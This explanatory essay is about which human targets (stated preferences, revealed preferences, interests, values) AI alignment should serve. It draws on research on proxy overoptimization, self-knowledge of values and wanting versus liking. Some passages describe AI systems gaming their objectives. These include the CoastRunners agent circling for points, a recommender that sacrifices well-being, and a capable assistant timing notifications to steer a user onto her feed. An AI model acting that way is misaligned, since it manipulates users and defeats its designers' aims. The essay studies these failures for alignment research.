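# Human values, stated desires and momentary wants as targets for AI

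## What an AI could be asked to serve

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. Researchers share that aim but use different terms for what AI should serve. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wanted machines to have the purpose we "really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles, a later statement by AI researchers, refer to "human values", and a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues refers to the user's intentions. Iason Gabriel compares the three in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and points out that desires, values and intentions are different things, which means that a system that serves one can fail to serve the others.

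A woman has an AI assistant that manages her phone and calendar, and she has told it that she wants quiet evenings alone. Over the next ten evenings, she opens a video feed on eight and phones a friend on two. She also rates her mood at the end of each day, and her two best ratings follow the phone calls. The assistant has a record of all this and must arrange the eleventh evening. It would hold her calls if it went by what she said, have the feed ready if it went by what she usually did, and ring the friend if it went by how she felt.

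It isn't obvious which record an AI should follow. She may have asked for solitude after a bad week at work. The feed's designers want her to open it. Two good evenings are little evidence, and she may ring her friend only when she is already cheerful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general difficulty: people's preferences come in layers with different time horizons, and it is unclear which layer a system should treat as authoritative.

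### The terms

Her *statement* is the sentence she gave the assistant. It is both evidence about her and an order, and an assistant may have reason to obey it even where it is poor evidence. A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer, either when asked or when giving an instruction. Strictly speaking, a preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a person's evaluation of one thing relative to another. "Quiet evenings alone" does not specify the alternative. If she meant alone rather than out with colleagues, the phone calls do not contradict her.

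A *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that a person's choices imply when taken at face value. She chose the feed on eight evenings and the friend on two, so her revealed preference is for the feed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not go that far, and the prevailing view is still that preferences are mental states. On that view, her choices are only evidence of what she prefers, and they can be misleading.

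A *desire* is any state that moves a person towards an outcome, for a minute or for years. The person need not *endorse* it, that is, approve on reflection of having it or acting on it. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. Someone can crave a mango, have none in the house and still not go to the shop. In the same way, the woman may have wanted to ring her friend on all eight evenings she spent with the feed. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to a thing's seeming good, to attention or to a kind of learning. The choice of theory matters in her case because she is more disposed to use the feed, although the ratings suggest that the call gives her more pleasure.

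A *momentary want* is a desire tied to the present situation, such as a tired person's urge to open a social media feed at nine o'clock. The urge may pass, and the person may regret acting on it.

An *interest* is something that is good for her whether or not she wants it, such as enough sleep or people to turn to. A *value* is something that matters to her in its own right and over time, whether or not she can name it. Friendship may be one of her values, and so may solitude. The mood ratings are some evidence that friendship is one, but a good dinner also lifts the mood, so telling a value from a desire takes further tests.

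*Reward* is a signal that reinforces behaviour, in a brain or in a trained system. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, it is a number that the system learns to maximise. A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which Gabriel quotes, compares reward to pleasure and pain. The comparison is loose even for animals, since rats without a working dopamine reward system can still enjoy tastes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When the woman watches her feed in the evening, there may be two such signals, neither of which is one of her values. One is in her brain and makes her more likely to open the feed the next day. The other is in the recommender system and rises with every minute she watches.

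### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel considers six things an AI could align with, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine. The assistant's job in the case of the ten evenings would be quite different depending on which of the six it aligned with.

| Target | The AI does | The woman's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | holds her calls and leaves the feed alone, since she watches it by herself |
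| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | works out that she is after rest, and mutes the feed as well |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | has the feed ready at nine |
| Informed preferences or desires | what she would want if she were rational and informed | acts on what she would choose with her mood ratings in front of her, perhaps a call |
| Interests or well-being | what is best for her, objectively speaking | protects her sleep and her friendships, whatever she says or clicks |
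| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | also weighs what she owes the friend, and does not trick her into calling |

Hardly anyone argues that an AI should follow instructions literally. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles, never finishing the race. The woman's instruction also fails when taken literally, though less dramatically. An evening spent on the feed is still an evening alone, so an assistant that followed only her words would have no grounds to interfere.

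Serving her intention would fix that, but the machine would need to understand language and the customs behind it well, and people also form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful. It is also unclear which intention counts. Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. For the woman, these might be no calls, some rest, a clear head in the morning, and an evening she looks back on with approval. That evening could well include a phone call. Großmann adds that unless someone specifies the relevant intention in advance, almost any bad result can pass for "unintended" afterwards.

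A machine can observe behaviour all the time, without asking. But many different goals would make the same behaviour optimal, so any numerical inference from her ten evenings needs assumptions about how she turns goals into choices. Gabriel thinks the philosophical problem is worse, because it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. They have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. They also adapt to their circumstances, and he cites Amartya Sen's observation that a person with little hope is more easily reconciled to deprivation. If her friends have rarely picked up, the woman may have stopped ringing them, and her choices would then look like indifference.

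Asking what she would want with full information and clear reasoning removes some of these errors. But the AI can then no longer rely only on what it observes, because someone has to decide how to correct the observations. Corrected desires may also still be harmful, since on David Hume's view of rationality, which Gabriel cites, a perfectly informed and consistent person can aim to harm herself or someone else. Interests avoid that problem, and there is fair agreement that the core ones are health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. But stealing may be in a person's interest without being permissible, and knowing what is good for one person does not settle how to weigh it against what is good for another.

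This is how Gabriel arrives at values, by which he means moral beliefs about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He concludes that AI should follow moral principles that let a person direct it within limits, and that the hard part is finding a fair way to choose those principles when people disagree. What matters to one particular woman is a different subject. Friendship can be one of her personal values even if she has no moral duty to ring anyone. Here, "value" without "moral" before it means a personal value.

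His list has no separate entry for personal values. Informed desires come closest, but they depend on predicting what a person would want under conditions that never occur. Interests also differ from values, because they concern what is good for her even if she never cares about it.

Alignment research often doesn't distinguish between the possible targets. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably as names for the target. They propose keeping "values" for the most general and abstract level, "goals" for what values lead people to pursue in a given context, and "preferences" for priorities among options. Their review covers papers only up to November 2023, and a single coder classified them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026),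 in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% don't define values and 82% use preferences as a substitute for them. The 79% figure is uncertain because the readers often disagreed about whether a paper defines value (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

### Why a small gap grows

For a weak AI system, the targets often overlap enough that a rough stand-in, or *proxy*, will do. But a system that gets good at pursuing the proxy will find the cases where the proxy differs from the real aim.

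*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example similar to the woman's feed. The designer of a recommender system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Each is represented by a number, and the benefit is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the numbers' squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

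The designer's best outcome is 5 on each count, which uses up the budget and gives a total of 20. The system instead ends at about 7.1 on revenue and on engagement quality and at 0 on the other two. Its own score is 14.1, compared with 10 in the best arrangement, but the total is also 14.1, compared with 20. In the simulation, which starts from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total improves for a while, levels off and then drops below its starting point, whichever two of the four the designer picks.

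They also prove a general version. Suppose the things a person cares about compete for limited resources, so that none of them can grow without bound while the person's overall benefit stays above a given level. Then optimising a fixed objective that omits one of these things will eventually push the benefit below any chosen level, provided the omitted thing can fall far enough. Evenings are certainly limited in this way. Friendships do lapse, but how far one can decline is an empirical question.

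A proxy can go wrong by including something irrelevant as well as by leaving something out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that can produce three outputs, of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A proxy that mixes quality with something irrelevant scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. The proxy still looks sound in ordinary use, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the system produces the worst one only 2% of the time.

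These figures imply that searching harder with the same proxy first raises the average quality and then lowers it. With a single random draw, the average is 0.74. If the system draws four times and keeps the output with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84. With a hundred draws, it finds the bad output 87% of the time and keeps it because it scores highest, so the average falls to 0.47.

Language models show a similar rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of *K*, the statistical distance (KL divergence) between the optimised model and the original, and later declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting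 scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Doubling the distance one can usefully go therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Both experiments used a model in place of the human, so they measured the gap between two models' scores, and the gap between a score and what someone values could be larger.

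The extreme case is so far theoretical. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer provides an impractical amount of information about what people want. In their model, random behaviour is safe and an agent of limited capability does good. They grant that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been benign.

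An assistant that the woman can overrule tomorrow is not in that agent's position, provided she notices what there is to overrule. If its target were her revealed preferences, a clumsy assistant would offer her a few more videos than she would like. A much more capable one could find out which notification, at what hour, gets her to spend an evening on her feed that she would have spent on the phone. By that standard, her choices would then confirm that it had served her well.

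## How people can be wrong about what they value

The woman with the assistant says that she wants quiet evenings alone, and she means it. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that people in her position are often mistaken, even though they are talking about themselves. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, they argue that people hold beliefs about their own values, and that these beliefs can be false like any others.

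### Beliefs about values

Wentworth and Lorell start from things people commonly say. One person thought they wanted something, tried it and found it "pretty meh". Another pursued a goal for years and now thinks it was a social script. A third is embarrassed by what they believed, as a teenager, to be the highest aim of human life. When the first person says "I thought I wanted it", they are describing an opinion they now consider wrong, rather than an urge that has passed.

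Wentworth and Lorell distinguish two senses of "learning". A pigeon that pecks a key more often because pecking has brought food has learned in the sense that its behaviour has adapted, but it need not have any picture of how the key works. An engineer who studies the key learns *about* it by forming a picture of the mechanism and revising it when the evidence contradicts it. Wentworth and Lorell claim that people learn about their values in the engineer's way. They take the fact that remarks like "I thought I wanted it" sound natural as strong evidence that the brain holds something like beliefs about values.

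People sometimes say they were wrong about what they valued, but such remarks are weaker evidence than Wentworth and Lorell suggest. People also say they thought their luck had changed and then found that it hadn't, and nobody concludes that luck is something one can be right or wrong about. The remarks do show that people have opinions about what matters to them. Wentworth and Lorell's second post takes up the separate question of whether there is anything for those opinions to be right or wrong about.

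The first post deals with where evidence about values comes from. Someone with a false belief about a river can check it by looking at the river. But philosophers since David Hume have generally accepted that a description of how the world is can't, by itself, settle how it ought to be (the "is-ought gap" of the title), so there seems to be nothing to check a belief about a value against. Wentworth and Lorell pair this puzzle with the unclear role of the brain's reward signals, which are clearly not values but seem to influence what people come to value.

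In one proposal, people estimate how much they value things, and reward is the evidence they use. A pleasant response to something raises the estimate and an unpleasant one lowers it, much as a thermometer reading shifts an estimate of the temperature. These estimates belong to the same system as the person's other beliefs, so learning a fact can change them too.

Treating reward as evidence also helps to explain why people don't simply try to stimulate their own reward signals, a practice AI researchers call *wireheading*. An agent that wants reward for its own sake has good reason to seize control of the signal, but one that uses reward to find out what it values gains nothing from a false reading, just as a dieter gains nothing by rigging the bathroom scales. Wentworth and Lorell credit an idealised version of the model to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who designed it mainly to avoid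 wireheading.

If a value and the belief about it are separate, people can be wrong in two ways. They can believe that they value something when they don't, as all three remarks describe. They can also value something while sincerely denying that they do. None of the remarks is an example of this second error, but its possibility follows from the rest of the account, which doesn't limit mistakes to the first kind.

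The woman could be wrong about what she values. Suppose she also says that she doesn't care for company in the evenings. Her two best mood ratings came after phone calls, and if a year of evenings went the same way, she would have some reason to say "I thought I wanted to be alone". Even if she were wrong, her assistant would not necessarily be right, because its reading of her values could also be mistaken and is based on less evidence than she has.

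### The ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the process with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries them for the first time and enjoys them, so his estimate of their value goes up. Then someone tells him they are ant larvae. He pictures himself eating squirming larvae and feels disgusted, so his estimate drops. Someone else says they are very healthy. He already values health, so his estimate rises again to the extent that he believes this person, even though he gets no pleasant feeling from the news.

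Finally, he thinks about the disgust. He knows he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which could have produced the disgust whatever he really valued. The disgust is weaker evidence about his values than it seemed, so he undoes part of the downgrade, although he may still feel somewhat disgusted.

Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Lorell explained it to a reader using the example of a wet pavement. Rain or a sprinkler could have wet it, so seeing that it is wet makes rain more likely. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely again, because the pavement would have been wet anyway.

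The post gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose disgust has only two possible causes. One is a hard-wired insect aversion, which is triggered in 50% of people who hear what escamoles are. The other is real disvalue, meaning that the person's own values count against the food, and this holds for 30%. The causes are independent, and either one always produces disgust. A hundred people would then divide as follows:

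| | Real disvalue | No real disvalue |
|---|---|---|
| **Aversion fires** | 15 people, disgusted | 35 people, disgusted |
| **Aversion does not fire** | 15 people, disgusted | 35 people, not disgusted |

Before the man feels anything, the probability that he really disvalues the food is 0.30. His disgust rules out the 35 people in the bottom right of the table. Of the remaining 65, 30 have real disvalue, so the probability rises to 30/65, or 0.46. If he then learns that the aversion fired, only the top row is left, where 15 of 50 people have real disvalue, so the probability falls back to 0.30.

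The same calculation in symbols, with *V* for real disvalue, *A* for the aversion and *D* for disgust, is:

P(*V* | *D*) = P(*V*) / P(*D*) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

P(*V* | *D*, *A*) = P(*V* | *A*) = 0.30

Once the aversion is triggered, he will feel disgusted whether or not he likes escamoles, so the disgust isn't evidence about his values. Discounting the disgust returns him to the evidence he had before he felt sick, but gives him no new reason to think he likes them.

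The man in the post undoes only part of the downgrade, whereas here the probability returns to its starting value. The difference comes from the assumption that the aversion always produces disgust. If each cause alone produced disgust 80% of the time, and both together 96% of the time, the disgust would raise the probability to 0.49 and learning of the aversion would then lower it to 0.34.

The result also depends heavily on the two causes being independent. Perhaps a lifetime of finding insects repellent affects what a person cares about, so that 50% of people with the aversion have real disvalue, compared with 10% of those without it. The overall figure is still 30%, but disgust raises the probability of real disvalue to 0.55, and learning that the aversion fired lowers it only to 0.50, so the man would be wrong to dismiss his disgust. One reader of the post asked how anyone knows that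 hard-wired reactions aren't values. The calculation can't answer this because it assumes that the aversion and the disvalue are different things.

### Evidence from psychology

Wentworth and Lorell rely on everyday remarks. Psychologists have run experiments on self-knowledge, but most of these concern something other than values.

The classic source is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. It describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it. The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but they may still have been right about what they value. A shopper who credited the knit, for example, may value stockings that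 last.

Studies of this kind can show an error across a group but can't identify who made it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face of each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

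Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The reasons people gave for choices they had not made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

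Later studies often found higher detection rates. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), 88 participants caught 107 of 264 manipulated answers (40.5%). In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), the detection rate among 87 adolescents was about 10% at the time but over 50% when the researchers asked afterwards. Participants may therefore notice the swap and keep quiet.

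Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people in two experiments. In the first, 41 participants chose between photographs on a screen. The computer swapped eight of their choices and showed the wrong picture for five seconds before asking for reasons. Participants pointed out 56.4% of the swaps during the task, and 92.1% when swaps they could identify afterwards were included. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten of the 41 pointed out none of the swaps during the task, and nine of them said later that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

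People who know about a trick may find it easy to work out where it happened, so the 92.1% could be somewhat too high. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers had explained anything, which would be unlikely if they were blind to the swaps. Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original study had ruled out participants being afraid to speak up. Differences in design may account for part of the disagreement. People have little reason to suspect a swap when they are holding a photograph they saw come across the table, and Johansson and colleagues used three swaps while Grassi and colleagues used eight.

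The original 13% is therefore a poor guide to how often people lose track of their choices. But the newer study doesn't make the reasons people give look any more reliable, since eight of the ten silent participants said they had offered reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. Both studies' results can also be explained without anyone being wrong about a value. Most people don't care much which of two strangers is prettier, and someone who finds them about equal loses little by going along with the swap.

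For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). A hidden slip of paper then peeled off the form, leaving reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that mass government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden might now appear to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to explain three ratings, two of which now meant the opposite of what the person had intended.

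Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to catch its reversal. Even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, participants missed 31.4% of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than the rest.

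The result concerns people's moral values, and it challenges the view that survey answers reveal those values directly. But it doesn't show that people have false beliefs about what they value. Those who noticed something usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and those who didn't may have trusted the form. Many of the statements also set two goods against each other. A person who cares about both privacy and safety can defend either answer on surveillance without misrepresenting either value, though they have lost track of how they weighed the two.

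Altering people's answers sometimes changes their later attitudes. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on political issues during a Swedish general election campaign to place them in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and the researchers reported a shift in voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried a similar method in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident when defending altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. The researchers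 suggest that people look at their own answers and infer the reasons behind them.

A false record can produce the preference it describes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments come to like the option they rejected more than they did before, within seconds of being handed it as their choice. If the woman's assistant told her that she prefers the feed to her friend, she might begin to, and she would probably say she had found out something about herself.

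Errors about future feelings are closer to what Wentworth and Lorell have in mind. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert study *affective forecasting*, people's predictions of how they will feel. In a 1998 study they published with colleagues, assistant professors expected to be much happier in the years after getting tenure than after being refused it. Former assistant professors reported similar happiness whether or not they had received tenure. Wilson and Gilbert concluded from this and other studies that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them.

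Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the questions caused part of the gap between forecast and reported feelings. People forecast how they would feel about the event, but later reported how they felt in general, when the event may not have been on their minds. Wilson and Gilbert replied the next year that the bias also appears in studies without this mismatch. If feelings are evidence about values, a professor who wrongly forecasts how tenure will feel is wrong about what the evidence will be, and could easily form a false belief about a value as a result. But a wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a false belief, because people get used to good things. Someone who is no happier five years after getting tenure may still value the security a great deal.

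These experiments make it more plausible that people are wrong about themselves, but they also cast doubt on the testimony that Wentworth and Lorell's argument starts from. "I thought I wanted X" is a report about a past state of mind, often one from years ago. If people can misdescribe a choice they made a minute earlier, they can also misdescribe what they used to want. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in a footnote that they are using stated values as a proxy for values when they cite such remarks.

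### Discovery or change

Several readers on LessWrong objected that people who say "I thought I wanted X" have not discovered anything about their values. One wrote that if he tries something and is disappointed, he has learned about the thing. If he likes escamoles when he first eats them, he sees little sense in asking whether he always liked them. He also argued that the embarrassed teenager developed new values while growing up, rather than discovering values that had been there all along. Another reader added that people also say "I used to care deeply about that", and that such people claim to have been right about their values at the time.

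Suppose the woman says next spring that she had thought she wanted quiet evenings. Her statement would fit any of three cases. She may not have known what a silent flat would be like. She may have wanted solitude in the autumn and stopped wanting it by the spring. Or she may have cared about company all along and failed to see it, and only in this case was she wrong about what she valued.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are fictional, but that the person can still be wrong about them. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, a "squirgle". No squirgle exists, but a viewer can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch. Similarly, readers can find out things about Harry Potter and be wrong about him, because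 the books describe him fairly consistently. In this comparison, the brain's reward signals are the screen on which a person's values appear.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, the squirgle is a thing because it compresses the video. Describing the video as many views of one object takes far less information than listing every dot on the screen. In the same way, someone's values are a thing to the extent that a consistent set of valuations gives a short description of their reward signals.

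This lets them separate discovery from change. If a viewer notices a feathery patch on the squirgle and then finds it in the earlier footage too, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. If the earlier footage consistently shows a different squirgle, the squirgle has changed. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as changes in values, because the body starts to give different reward signals. Their example of a discovery is a person who thinks he values power, even if others are somewhat worse off for it, but feels squeamish when he has the chance to gain it by harming someone. If he would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time, he was wrong about his values all along.

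Under this criterion, the objection depends on how phone calls affected the woman in the past. If they already lifted her mood last year, when she was praising solitude, she was mistaken about herself, but if they didn't until she moved to a new city, she changed. Nobody has a recording of her reward signals, so she would have to rely on her memory or on whatever mood ratings the assistant had kept.

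Even a full recording would leave some room for argument about whether values had changed. One commenter gave the example of rats, which dislike very salty food but seek it out when they are short of salt. This could mean that the rat's attitude to salt has changed, or that it has valued a stable balance in its body throughout. Wentworth and Lorell's criterion favours whichever description is shorter overall, so values have changed only if two sets of them describe the rewards better than one. That seems right for the rat. When a person goes from loving parties to loving quiet dinners, it is harder to say whether a constant value such as "closeness to people" is a shorter description or just a vaguer one.

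They also accept that the whole approach depends on a person's rewards compressing well, which is an empirical question. If they don't, a sceptic who says that there are no values to be wrong about "would be entirely correct". Neither post measures how well rewards compress. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth still wrote that we don't really know whether human values are "A Thing at all".

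### Whether reflection leads anywhere

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he objects to calling this change "learning" because that suggests they are getting closer to something. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), written before the two posts, he proposes that the brain attaches a *valence*, a positive or negative score, to each thought. A positive thought tends to stay in mind, and if it is a plan, the person is likely to carry it out. The scores ultimately come from innate drives such as hunger, pain and the wish to be liked, but experience spreads them from one idea to another.

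When people reflect on what matters, they think about particular outcomes, about how to think, and about what sort of person they are. These thoughts have valences, which often conflict and which change as a result of the thinking. Byrnes sees no reason why reflection should converge on a well-defined answer. He contrasts it with mathematics, where someone who accepts certain axioms is committed to whatever follows from them, regardless of the order in which they work it out. In reflection, a person who comes to like a way of thinking, such as trusting their gut, has changed the rules for the next step. Where they end up may depend on the steps they took, or they may keep cycling through the same views. Because people's drives differ in strength, Byrnes expects that even if reflection did settle, it would settle on different answers for different people.

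If the woman reflects on her evenings, her conclusion may depend on what she thinks of first. She may see her wish to ring her friend as a weakness to overcome if she starts from the idea that she is independent, or see her independence as an excuse if she starts from her friend's last birthday. Either starting point could lead to a stable view, and on Byrnes's account neither view has to be the one she held all along without knowing it.

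Wentworth replied that the first post makes a more modest claim than Byrnes supposed, namely that the brain reasons as though there were such a thing as "our values" to learn about. He compared this to a program that assumes its input shows the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, when the input actually comes from a webcam. The program would try to work out the positions of patterns that don't exist. So the first post, taken alone, shows that people treat their beliefs about values as correctable, but not that those beliefs are ever true or false. Showing that they can be true or false requires the second post and its bet on compression.

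Even if Byrnes is right, people can still make some mistakes about what they value. The man who thought he valued power was wrong about how he would react to hurting people. For that to be a mistake, his reactions need only have followed a steady pattern so far, wherever a lifetime of reflection would take him. Byrnes's argument does cast doubt on the idea that each person has one complete set of values, hidden behind mistaken beliefs, that more thought would uncover. The dispute is also partly about words. Byrnes prefers to use "values" for roughly what people say when asked what their values are, which leaves little room for sincere error, and he would call most of what Wentworth describes "desires".

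### Which rewards count as errors

If half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, the viewer will conclude that the set is faulty, not that half of the squirgle has become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush in the same way. Drugs are well known to interfere with reward, so a person who feels the rush should conclude that something is disturbing the reward signal. This is the same calculation as in the ant larvae example, with the drug in place of the insect aversion.

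A reader replied that the comparison fails here. In a film of a real apple, there is a fact about whether the apple turned blue, but in a computer-generated video the blue patch is as much a part of the video as anything else, and a viewer could include it in the description. Similarly, someone who loves singing may find it meaningless while ill. She can say that illness distorts her rewards, or that she values singing when she is healthy, and both fit everything she has felt. The reader thought that real disagreements about values often have this form. Some people are horrified by the idea of an experience machine, which would give them a perfect but entirely simulated life, while others can't see what they would be missing. If two such people had the same history of rewards, no further data would show which had interpreted it correctly.

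Wentworth accepted that the data may not settle the matter, but regarded this as normal. He gave the example of an ideal gas, in which the standard model says particle velocities follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance proportional to the temperature. Someone who knew every velocity would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature, even though the model contains nothing but particles. Temperature is nonetheless a useful concept. Two people who interpret similar rewards differently would have different *priors*, the assumptions they start with before seeing any evidence, and Wentworth supposed that these have some physical basis in the brain.

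The example shows that a quantity can be useful even if the facts don't fully determine it, but not that the remaining uncertainty about values is small. For a gas, the relative uncertainty in the temperature is roughly √(2/*N*), where *N* is the number of velocity measurements. With a million measurements it is about 0.14%, so any two people with reasonable priors will practically agree. The two people arguing about the experience machine still disagree, and neither has reason to expect that another ten years of experience would bring them to agreement.

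Byrnes raised a related worry in the discussion of the second post. Some people who take a drug say that it's great, rather than that it is interfering with their rewards. He suggested that the difference depends on how they feel about the thought of *themselves pursuing the drug*. A person who finds that thought unpleasant, perhaps because friends would disapprove, will describe the craving as an intrusion from outside, while a person who likes the thought will describe it as something they want. If so, calling a reward an error expresses a further preference rather than detecting a fault. The reply was that the model allows for this, since a person can put one value on the drug and another on being someone who takes it. That is true, but it doesn't settle which of the two values should take priority.

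Wentworth and Lorell's own answers about sadists show how much depends on that choice, since an early answer treats a sadist's pleasure as doubtful evidence of what he values and a later one treats it as what he values. A reader of the first post asked about a sadist who enjoys hurting people but disapproves of it and refrains. The reply was that the sadist can treat his pleasure as the man treated his disgust at the larvae. If he is sure that a hard-wired response to other people's pain causes the pleasure, he has less reason to believe that he values hurting anyone. In 2025, another reader described a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. Wentworth mentioned practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping one's friends, and then said that if nearly everybody enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values people should do it.

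Drugs raise the same difficulty over longer periods. The second post treats a drug rush as interference, but in the 2025 discussion Wentworth said that heroin can overwrite a person's values. Compression can reconcile the two claims, because one strange evening is easiest to describe as a glitch, while ten years of addiction may be easier to describe as a change in values. But then interference that lasts long enough stops counting as interference. Wentworth accepted something close to this for social influence. He is willing to count an idea picked up from others among a person's actual values once it sets off the right feelings directly. He thinks people usually have reason to guard against such changes beforehand, but no particular reason to undo them afterwards.

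## How to tell a value from a desire

Years of heroin use might change a person's values or only add a very strong desire. Telling which has happened requires a feature that distinguishes values from other desires. Philosophers and alignment researchers have proposed several, mostly based on the observation that a person can be drawn to something without caring about it. Brain experiments support part of that observation.

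### "Wanting" and "liking"

In the 1980s, the dominant theory in neuroscience was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge, now at the University of Michigan, believed it too until his experiments on rats contradicted it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how he measured pleasure. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces show whether they enjoy a taste.

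In some of the rats, a nerve poison removed 98–99% of the dopamine from two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and they then gaped at it, so the licking was not just a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they didn't seem to enjoy it any more than before.

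Berridge concluded that the brain has one process for being drawn to a reward, which he calls "wanting", and another for enjoying it, which he calls "liking". The quotation marks are part of the terms. Ordinary wanting has a goal that the person could state. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting" depends more on reminders of the reward and on the state of the dopamine system when those reminders appear.

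"Wanting" comes and goes because it depends on reminders. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, researchers took rats that had learned to associate a sound with sugar and injected a stress-related brain chemical into their nucleus accumbens, one of the brain's reward regions. The higher dose tripled the bursts of pressing on the sugar lever during the sound and for half a minute afterwards, and amphetamine had a similar effect. Neither increased pressing at other times. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* interprets the amphetamine result as evidence that the rats' expectations and ordinary wanting had not changed. Momentary wants may work like this in people. The woman with the assistant might feel a strong pull towards her feed when her phone lights up, and none ten minutes later.

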